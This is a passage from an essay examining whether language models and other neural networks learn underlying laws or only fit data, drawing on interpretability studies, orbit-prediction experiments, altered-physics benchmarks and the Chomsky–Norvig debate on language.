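Interpretability researchers study how networks compute their outputs. In 2024, they found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared when the bridge was named or described without being named, in several languages, and when the model was shown pictures of it. When researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the pattern was a cause of the model's output, not just correlated with it.

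Beckmann and Queloz conclude from such findings that models contain several levels of organisation at once, from memorised fragments and crude statistical shortcuts to compact procedures that connect many facts. They suggest asking which kind of mechanism handles a particular task, instead of whether a model as a whole understands. This seems right, and it makes premise 2 hard to assess, because the premise treats everything a model does as one thing.

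Researchers disagree about how readable a network is as a whole. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. But Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's version made a language model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

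In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the untangling was mostly unnecessary. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he counted have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He thinks many units that seem to mix unrelated things started with one job and added related ones. One began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

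He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. Even if they are right, knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing the procedure that thousands of them carry out together.

The largest research teams have adopted more modest goals. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explained that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring what models compute but don't write down.

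Some tools for this are improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation, including intermediate results in its reasoning. But these tools show what a model represents more readily than how it arrived at those representations. The best-understood cases also may not be typical, because they are the ones researchers were able to explain. Anthropic's 2025 paper calls its own examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". The evidence is enough to reject the claim that language models contain no mechanisms, but not enough to estimate how much of their ability comes from mechanisms rather than shortcuts.

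### Zenil's argument about compression

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and two co-authors make a more precise charge of curve fitting, which doesn't depend on counting parameters. They argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) that training a model to predict text compresses the text statistically and does not amount to inferring the programs that could have generated it.

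Their standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data x seen so far, and gives the data the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A program one bit longer counts half as much, so short explanations dominate. The forecast for the next symbol is the weight of x with that symbol added, divided by the weight of x. No computer can calculate M exactly, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that language models approximate it, because a lower loss lets the model encode the text as a shorter program.

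Zenil and colleagues reply that such programs contribute only part of M, and not necessarily most of it. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the probabilities in its training text. It does not list candidate programs or favour short ones. More compute can bring the model closer to those probabilities, but it does not change the goal.

Zenil and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, a hidden rule generated a string of bits, and each method saw the first 16 and predicted the next 64. A small transformer got 54 per cent right, barely better than guessing, and recovered none of the 48 rules tested. Methods that searched a list of 11,250 candidate rules got up to 75 per cent right, and one recovered 18 of the 48 rules. We can conclude little about language models from this, as the researchers acknowledge. The transformer learned from those 16 bits alone, while the search methods had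 a list that contained the answer.

In a more relevant test, Zenil and colleagues used 26 real language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They had the models predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a mixture of 177,591 simple programs, weighted so that shorter programs count more. "Output 1 for ever" takes 3.58 bits to specify and counts about 117,000 times as much as one of the most complicated rules, which takes 20.43 bits.

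They also used a very simple code that ignores such rules and mostly counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth never needs more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits beyond what the code needs to encode a sequence. After 24 digits, every language model had exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The best model needed 4.5 bits more than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

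However, the limit of 3.32 bits depends on giving the code a weight of one tenth. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight would. Three others kept falling further behind. Zenil and colleagues conclude that no effect of scale is established in either direction. One family of models moved towards the program-weighted mixture as size increased, another moved away, and putting spaces between the digits changed the results again. All the models tested are also far smaller than the leading ones.

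Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the theoretical part in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, where they dispute that this kind of training merely matches a distribution. They point out that a learner with limited computing power can't always use the program that generated the data, even if it's short. For example, Conway's Game of Life has a few simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off. A learner with unlimited computing power could just run them. A limited learner does better to learn the regular ways in which certain shapes persist, move and collide, which aren't written in the rules.

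They call what such a learner can extract epiplexity, the information that ends up in the model when it describes the data as briefly as its computing power allows. A rough measure of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. By this measure, a model can contain more structure than the program that produced its data. Similarly, a chemist can use the gas laws without following individual molecules, and that isn't considered curve fitting.

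This answers the claim that statistical training can produce only statistics. The network that learned modular addition answers it too, since its loss had no term for short programs either. The network's design and weight decay favored a compact rule. Zenil and colleagues accept that networks can learn algorithms, but argue that the loss alone doesn't guarantee it. That is true, but it leaves open how often it happens. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar tasks.

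In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) defends the models on other grounds, comparing training to experimental method. Two passages that differ in one word and continue differently show that the word matters, and a huge and varied body of text contains many such comparisons. He concludes that training does more than interpolate or fit a formula, but adds that the resulting "laws" are numerous, complicated and tied to particular contexts, unlike the laws of physics. Critics who want one law behind language would say this is their objection to the models.

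### What parameter counts imply for premises 2 and 3

Language models have too few parameters to fit all their training text the way von Neumann said he could fit an elephant. John Morris and colleagues estimate in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, could store about 0.25 trillion bits. Its fitted loss was 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token, so memorising all 1.4 trillion training tokens would have taken a further 3.9 trillion bits. Chinchilla had room for about 6 per cent of that, so it must have predicted most of its text from patterns that many passages share.

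Those patterns could still be shortcuts. Premise 2, that the models fit data without finding the mechanism, is true of only some tasks, and researchers can't tell which from the number of parameters. Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because training can turn a memorising network into one that has the exact rule. But scaling may still not reliably produce the mechanism for every task people care about. To test this weaker claim, researchers need tasks whose rule they already know, such as the motion of planets under gravity, and cases far enough from the training data for a shortcut to fail.

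## Experiments on whether networks learn the law behind the data

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network finds the law behind its data, because physicists know the law and a computer can simulate as many orbits as training requires. In the best-known test, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that their network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not apply Newton's law of gravity when they trained it on a new task. Krishnan and the neuroscience essay on "prediction without compression" both rely on this result. Later experiments have explained part of it and disputed another part.

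### Ten million simulated solar systems

Each simulated system had a star and one to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network could predict a planet's next position the way a language model predicts the next word. The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, slightly more than the 2018 language model ELMo. It was trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million systems.

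On systems it had never seen, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect prediction). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

The simulated planets do not attract one another, so each follows an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws are therefore enough to predict every orbit in the training data. The data includes no effects that Newton's law explains but Kepler's laws do not, such as Jupiter's small pull on Saturn.

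### The inductive bias probe

When a learner has only a few examples, its predictions depend heavily on its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements from an orbit will first look for a formula that uses masses, distances and velocities. Vafa and colleagues designed a test, the inductive bias probe, to find out whether a network has a similar preference. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. This specifies which facts determine what happens next, such as the masses, relative positions and velocities in an orbit. Together these facts are the system's state.
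2. They create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. Each dataset uses a different, arbitrary rule.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained network on each dataset.
4. They give all the copies the same new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by state, each copy should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and usually different answers to inputs with different states.
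5. When states vary continuously, they compare the pattern of answers with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The probe measures which inputs the network treats as alike. It doesn't mark individual answers right or wrong, because many rules can fit a small dataset.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The network's outputs were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state. Its inductive bias was therefore not towards Newtonian mechanics.

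### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to describe the results. In symbolic regression, a program searches through possible formulas for one that matches a set of numbers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five random samples of the network's predictions, the program instead found:

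F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
F ∝ cos(cos(exp m₂))

When Vafa and colleagues applied the search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search itself worked. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in case a planet's tiny effect on its star had made the task too hard. This network's formula was simpler but still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/exp(r).

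They conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. We can conclude from the formulas that the network did not apply Newton's law, but not that it had five laws of its own. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and when predictions are poor, the search may return a different formula each time because none fits well. The second formula is nearly constant if m₁ is the planet's mass, since no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

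### Othello and a walk along a line

The same study includes two cases that don't involve physics. In the simpler one, a network reads a list of moves to the left or right along a line with two to five positions, and the state is the current position. Every network learned to predict only legal moves. They also did well on the probe when there were few positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions rose. The transformer did worse than four other designs, all of which process a sequence by updating a running memory.

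The other case is Othello, a board game in which the players place tiles on 64 squares. Networks trained on 20 million games chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, yet the probe showed only a weak tendency to organise games by the position of the tiles. The networks tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves as if they were the same board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The network had kept enough information for its training task but had lost some of the information about where the tiles were.

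The Othello results also raise doubts about the probe. An untrained transformer scored about the same as the trained one at treating identical boards alike (0.71 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect) and higher at telling different boards apart (0.84 against 0.62). But the trained transformer was much better at learning new tasks about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified the player with more tiles 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. Training on moves had evidently taught the transformer something useful about the board that the probe scores did not reflect. Among the trained networks, however, those with better probe scores tended to learn the new tasks better.

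### The same test on general language models

An appendix to the study reports a test of three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models were told that the planet was orbiting a sun, but the forces were called only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

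Within one system the masses don't change, so the models could have calculated every answer by dividing a single constant by the squared distance. All three could no doubt have stated Newton's law if asked, so their failure suggests that a model can state a law and still not identify when to use it. But this was a small experiment with one prompt, and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers.

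The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary, treats the results as evidence that AI is not ready to make scientific discoveries. It also says that the language models predicted the trajectories accurately before making up strange force laws, but the prompt gave them the trajectories, so this test did not measure how well they predict orbits.

### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

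Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had not learned Newton's law and found three causes.

One was the use of tokens for positions. A network starts with a random list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had trained and could recover a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points. Without an accurate measure of distance, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

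They studied this problem further with simulated points swinging back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the learned map was approximately

1 − R² = 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Lengthening the embeddings beyond about eight numbers didn't help. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 numbers to 768 made little difference and may have made the map slightly worse. Reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map, but fewer bins record positions less precisely.

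Even 7,000 bins are rather coarse for detecting gravity. Each is 0.0143 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly displacement by about the same amount, 0.0145 units, from one week to the next, and Jupiter's by about a twenty-seventh of that. A network with weekly data therefore can't estimate Jupiter's acceleration from a few recent positions and has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit.

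Liu and colleagues then gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. The network no longer had to learn which positions are close together, but small errors now built up as it continued from its own predictions. In some predictions, planets fell into the Sun or flew away. To counter this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the token version at every dataset size they tried.

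The network still didn't learn Newton's law, because it could see too much of the past. Newton's method needs only the two most recent positions:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration, which depends on the planet's current position relative to the Sun. A network given a hundred positions can instead use Kepler's method, which fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues along it.

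To find out which method a network used, Liu and colleagues looked for quantities that they could calculate from its internal activity with a simple weighted sum. The result depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse | Prediction of later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
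| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions gives better predictions because the noise largely averages out. Training a network to predict orbits therefore favours Kepler's method when a long history is available. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network only by withholding most of the history, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate.

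Describing the Keplerian network as a curve fitter makes it sound more like Ptolemy's epicycles than it is. An ellipse is a compact rule, and it was a great advance on epicycles. But it describes only a planet moving around one star, not how three bodies move when they pull on one another.

The Newtonian network also had an easier task than the original network, because the star's mass was the same in every simulated orbit and didn't have to be inferred. Reading the force from a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues caution that this method finds only quantities that researchers already know to look for, and that the network does not produce Newton's equations itself.

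### Whether the test damages the network

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so it may change what the network learned in training. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment with a network of the same size, but left the trained parameters unchanged and estimated the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

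These estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data. Estimates made directly from the positions had a correlation of 0.45, so the network had calculated something useful about force. After full fine-tuning, its force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true values. The planet's speed and distance from the star had become harder to read from the network, while the masses were as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

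Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. None of the networks tested learned to predict a simulated supernova well, and correlations between the weighted-sum estimates and the explosion's energy stayed at about 0.2 or below. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The network must have learned this during fine-tuning, since there was little sign of it beforehand.

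This is good evidence that the orbit network contained more physics than Vafa's team found. But the estimates were wrong by about 25 per cent on average, so the network did not contain an exact law. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to read by comparing results on the same 50 test sets, which probably makes the correlation look a little better than it should. Liu and colleagues similarly found approximate information about force in their long-history networks.

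It doesn't fully explain away the orbit network's failure either. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network uses its knowledge when it adapts to a new task, and fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a network. If ordinary fine-tuning destroys the knowledge, the network will still fail at the new task.

### Networks that act without an accurate model

LeCun and other critics want AI systems to learn world models, which would predict the consequences of actions, instead of predicting text, but this would not automatically solve the problem. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three such systems: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which LeCun helped to develop. The tasks were simple simulations, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart.

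Each system turns what it observes into a compact internal description and predicts how this will change after an action. If the world model is accurate, the description it predicts for the next moment should match the one it produces from the actual observation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured this agreement over many steps. In the cart task, TD-MPC2's R² after ten steps was 0.97 when it received the exact positions and speeds, but only 0.30 when it received images, mainly because speeds are hard to judge from a few frames.

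TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could still perform tasks well with these inaccurate predictions. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that learn directly which actions earn rewards, so that it planned with its predictions alone. In two of the three tasks, the version that worked from images did much worse, so the removed parts had been making up for its poor model of the world. LeWM has no such parts, and it could not swing the pole up when working from images.

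Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control proves a system has an accurate world model. They don't claim that all such systems have the same fault. Still, a new training goal does not by itself guarantee that a system will learn the mechanism.

### Disguised planets and cellular automata

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tried to reproduce Kepler's discovery with a language model. He simulated 30 years of observations from an Earth-like planet, recording the directions of its sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star. He gave the roughly 15,000 observations to ChatGPT Pro and told it that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment and had an extremely simple, almost geometrical explanation.

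The model first tried circles, then added more periodic terms, much as the popular story says Ptolemy's successors did. Later it found that a sum of two circles worked well, which Panchekha interprets as a Sun-centred model. After 67 minutes it stopped trying to improve this and described the data as a "rotating ray / breathing-orbit system". It never proposed ellipses for the two planets. When Panchekha revealed the answer, the model checked it for another 41 minutes and reported that the data supported it.

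Panchekha calls the model's insight "Copernican, but not Keplerian". The example is vivid, but it is only a single trial. Kepler knew that his numbers were directions in the sky, whereas the model was given a false description of them and had to work this out. Panchekha admits that hiding what the numbers were may have made the task too hard.

Krishnan trained small transformers on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a list of eight results is the complete rule. He also tried combinations of three or four simple wave equations. He takes the trials as a sign that networks approximate patterns without finding the rules that generate them.

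Krishnan's account is too brief to show how much the result depends on the networks or their training, so the trials work better as an illustration than as evidence. In a footnote, he passes on an important caveat from two language models he had asked to comment. The orbit experiment shows that a network did not learn the law under ordinary training, but it does not show that the network was unable to represent the law.

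### Discovering laws in altered worlds

Asking current language models to discover Newton's law would prove little, because the law appears many times in their training data. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) and several other recent studies therefore use imaginary worlds with different physics.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces. In some, gravity weakens faster with distance than in our world or changes with time, and others contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. A model can place particles in a world, watch how they move and test possible laws over several rounds. It must then explain the physics in words and submit a program that predicts new motions. It passes only if both the explanation and the predictions are good.

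Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 26 per cent of worlds with one attempt and in half with five. GPT-5.5 passed in 22 per cent with one attempt and 36 per cent with five. Both often failed when the world contained something hidden. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while those of Opus 4.7 continued to improve. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. This resembles the curve fitting that critics describe, but the two models' average explanation scores were nearly equal, and another language model assigned the scores.

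A harder test gives the model no problem to solve. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes and told them, "Explore freely and report what you learn." The researchers had secretly changed one law of physics in each of 14 rooms. A discovery counted only if the model stated the complete law, including when it applied, and had run experiments that supported it.

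GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 per cent of its runs and the other 11 models in none. In one room, a red and a blue ball changed colours whenever they collided. Astra identified two possible explanations: the balls might be exchanging colours, or each might be switching between red and blue at every collision. It collided two red balls, and they stayed red, which ruled out switching. In another room, a force on a red ball stopped for a while after any push. Astra postponed its planned experiment to investigate this, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash observed the ball start moving again and carried on with its plan.

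When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 29 per cent. Almost all its reports had good experimental support, but most described only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 17 per cent of runs but never had enough evidence. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how hard the rooms are. They also did not test Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

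### What carries over to large language models

The orbit experiments support a limited version of premise 2, which says that models fit data without finding the mechanism. Extremely accurate prediction did not guarantee that a network would apply the underlying law to a new task. But networks can fit data in very different ways, and one that encodes ellipses has found much more of the data's structure than one that only interpolates between points.

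These experiments can't establish premise 3, that more parameters and data never get a network from fitting observations to learning the mechanism behind them, because Vafa and colleagues did not vary the size of their network. Liu and colleagues found that longer embeddings did not help and that more data did, though with diminishing returns. Shortening the network's memory produced Newton's force. Design mattered more than scale here, but the networks were small and had a single task.

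The results also suggest when training will find a mechanism. For modular addition, the exact rule was more efficient than memorising, given enough examples. In the orbit experiments, ellipses predicted the data better than forces did, so nothing in training favoured Newton's law. Data on moons, comets and planets that disturb one another might change that, because a rule for single ellipses would no longer be enough.

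The largest language models may have about 90,000 times as many parameters as the orbit network. Their training text also includes Newton's law itself and thousands of problems solved with it, so they don't need to infer the law from a list of positions. Liu and colleagues limited their network to two positions, but developers couldn't limit a language model to the last two tokens, because the meaning of a sentence often depends on something much earlier.

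The altered worlds are a better guide to what language models can do with unfamiliar laws, although the models there can reason and run experiments as well as use what they learned in training. GPT-5.4 passed about 1 per cent of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds on a single attempt, and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed about 22 per cent. Models are therefore quickly getting better at finding hidden laws, from a low starting point, but the tests don't separate the effect of larger models from that of better training.

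## Whether language and intelligence have a simple underlying law

The comparison with Ptolemy counts against language models only if premise 5 is true and there is a compact mechanism to find. Epicycles look like a detour today because Newton's law of gravity can be written in one line. Nobody has found such a law for language or thought, and one critic who compares language models to epicycles concedes that intelligence may be irreducibly complex.

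### What a short law adds to a good fit

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig illustrates why a law is useful with the example of the US Supreme Court, whose justices all shake hands with one another when they meet. The number of handshakes among n justices is n(n − 1)/2, but one could also list the answers in a table for zero to nine justices, ending with 36. The formula and the table agree in every case that can arise today, but if Congress added a tenth justice, only the formula would give the answer, which is 45.

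Norvig was replying to Chomsky, who complained at a symposium in 2011 that researchers who study language statistically had adopted a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". Chomsky thinks science is a search for explanatory principles, and he compares gathering facts without them to collecting butterflies. Norvig answers that science has always needed both facts and explanatory principles. He also calls Newton's law of gravitation a trained model, because physicists estimate the constant G from experiments. On Norvig's reading, Chomsky accepts fitting one or two parameters and objects only to models with enormous numbers of them. They therefore disagree mainly about whether a short theory can describe language.

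### Short rules in grammar

The best case for a compact law of language is that the same few ideas turn up in different parts of grammar. Kodner and colleagues illustrate this with Principle A, which Chomsky proposed in 1981 for words such as "myself" and "herself". English speakers accept "I think she loves herself" but reject "I love herself" and "I think she loves myself". Principle A requires such a word to refer to the same person as the closest eligible noun or pronoun in the sentence's structure. "I love herself" breaks this rule because "herself" has no word to match, and "I think she loves myself" breaks it because "she" is closer to "myself" than "I" is.

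Subject-verb agreement also depends on how phrases nest inside one another, on features such as person and number, and on a limit on distance. So two patterns that look unrelated have a common explanation, somewhat as gravity explains both orbits and falling stones.

Knowing the rule also helps researchers test language models. GPT-2 scored 100 per cent on one set of BLiMP sentences meant to test Principle A, but Kodner and colleagues found that simply matching the pronoun to the first noun also works on those sentences. A better test would include sentences such as "The boys think Mary hurt herself", where that shortcut wrongly gives "themselves".

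A short rule can also cover an unlimited number of sentences. One of Chomsky's early examples was "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". However many times the speaker repeats "ever", the verb still has to agree with "she". A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words will fail once there are enough repetitions to put "she" outside that range. Norvig accepts this as a criticism of such models, but points out that other statistical models don't have this limit.

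### How much of a language such rules cover

Short rules often describe real usage less well than they seem to. Norvig tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone was right 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" reduced this to 75 per cent, because words such as "science", "society" and "ancient" are common. A model that listed every known word would be far more accurate, but we would learn little from it about how spelling works.

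Rules of grammar have exceptions too. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet Norvig found the sentence "It quaked her bowels". A grammarian can dismiss this as a mistake or relax the rule, but a looser rule may allow many sentences that nobody would say. A statistical model can record the use as rare. "It was a shock to people like myself" is a similar exception to Principle A, because "myself" has no other word to match. Linguists usually put such uses in a separate class with its own conditions.

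Chomsky also hoped to describe the differences between languages with a small number of switches. One switch would determine whether speakers can leave out a subject pronoun, as Spanish speakers do in "Tengo hambre" ("I'm hungry"). English is supposed to have this switch off, but English speakers leave out the subject when they say "Can't complain".

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira noted in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that an informal, incomplete grammar of English ran to more than 1,700 pages. They suggested that language researchers may be "doomed to complex theories" that lack the elegance of physics. Their advice, as Pereira (2009) summarised it, was to accept the complexity and use data.

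Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language:

| Kind of knowledge | Best estimate, in bits |
|---|---|
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| Sequences of sounds in words | 400,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sentence structure | 697 |

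For sentence structure, they used 111 textbook examples chosen to cover the main constructions of English. They counted how many ways a learner with no knowledge of grammar could group the words of each sentence into nested pairs. If n is one less than the number of words, this number is

C = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes about 14 bits. The total for the 111 sentences is 697 bits. The figure for meanings is 12 million bits, which comes from 40,000 words and idioms at 300 bits each.

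On these figures, sentence structure makes up about one part in 18,000 of what a speaker knows. Even with the highest estimate for structure and the lowest for everything else, its share would be less than 0.2 per cent. The calculations are deliberately rough, and counting groupings leaves out facts such as which verbs take an object. They also don't measure importance. A speaker relies on grammar in nearly every sentence but rarely needs the word "accordion". Still, they suggest that both sides are partly right. Syntax may well be as compact as Chomsky's followers believe, but most of what people learn about a language is knowledge of individual words.

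At about 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could store some 630 billion bits, which is 50,000 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for knowledge of English. That knowledge alone, as they measure it, can't explain why a model needs to be so large. Much of the difference is presumably knowledge of the world, which they did not count.

### Simple models, accurate models and frequency

Norvig connects his dispute with Chomsky to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who described two cultures in his field. Most statisticians assumed that a fairly simple process produced their data, and they estimated its parameters. A minority used whatever method predicted best, without expecting it to resemble the process in nature. Breiman defended the minority, warning that conclusions drawn from a simple model are about the model and may be wrong about the world if the model fits badly.

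Norvig thinks Chomsky keeps a simple model that doesn't fit what people actually say, and does so by treating what they say as outside the proper subject of linguistics. One could defend Chomsky by saying that physicists ignore friction when they look for laws of motion. Norvig answers that physicists still regard friction as part of physics.

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) rejects the search for hidden rules. He follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write, and who thought frequency of use was its main organising principle. On this view, a pattern is a rule if it is frequent and an exception if it is rare. Latin speakers called seventeen "seven-ten" but eighteen "two-from-twenty". The subtractive forms almost disappeared in the languages that developed from Latin. Italian, for example, has *diciotto*, "ten-and-eight".

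Mańczak's principle is a candidate for a simple law, though it describes how usage shapes a language, not how sentences are structured. Borchmann considers the success of language models a large-scale confirmation of it. He relies on the idea that an analysis is valid only if one can use it to rebuild the thing analysed, as chemists make water from hydrogen and oxygen. But successful reconstruction doesn't prove an analysis valid, because astronomers using Ptolemy's system could reconstruct the planets' positions from circles that do not exist. Frequency alone also doesn't explain the models' success. Borchmann notes that older models, which only counted word sequences, could not detect that "Anna likes cats" resembles "Lily loves dogs".

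### "The Bitter Lesson" and the reversed analogy

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their programs and lost to simpler methods that used more computing power. His argument can be used to reverse the comparison with epicycles, although he now considers language models a dead end.

Most chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed early systems that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge always helps at first but later holds back progress.

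If Sutton is right, the epicycles are the human knowledge that researchers add for each new problem, and the simple principles are learning and search. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so he thinks researchers should build in only the methods for acquiring those contents. The short law would then describe how a system learns, even if what it learns is as complicated as the world.

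Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a similar argument about brains in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of parameters. They also compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows of a comparably short set of rules for Go.

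Lillicrap and Kording think most human knowledge is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no one could work this out from a general principle. What people are born with must be much more compact, because human DNA contains at most six billion bits, and much of that is redundant or unrelated to the brain. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns before asking how it works.

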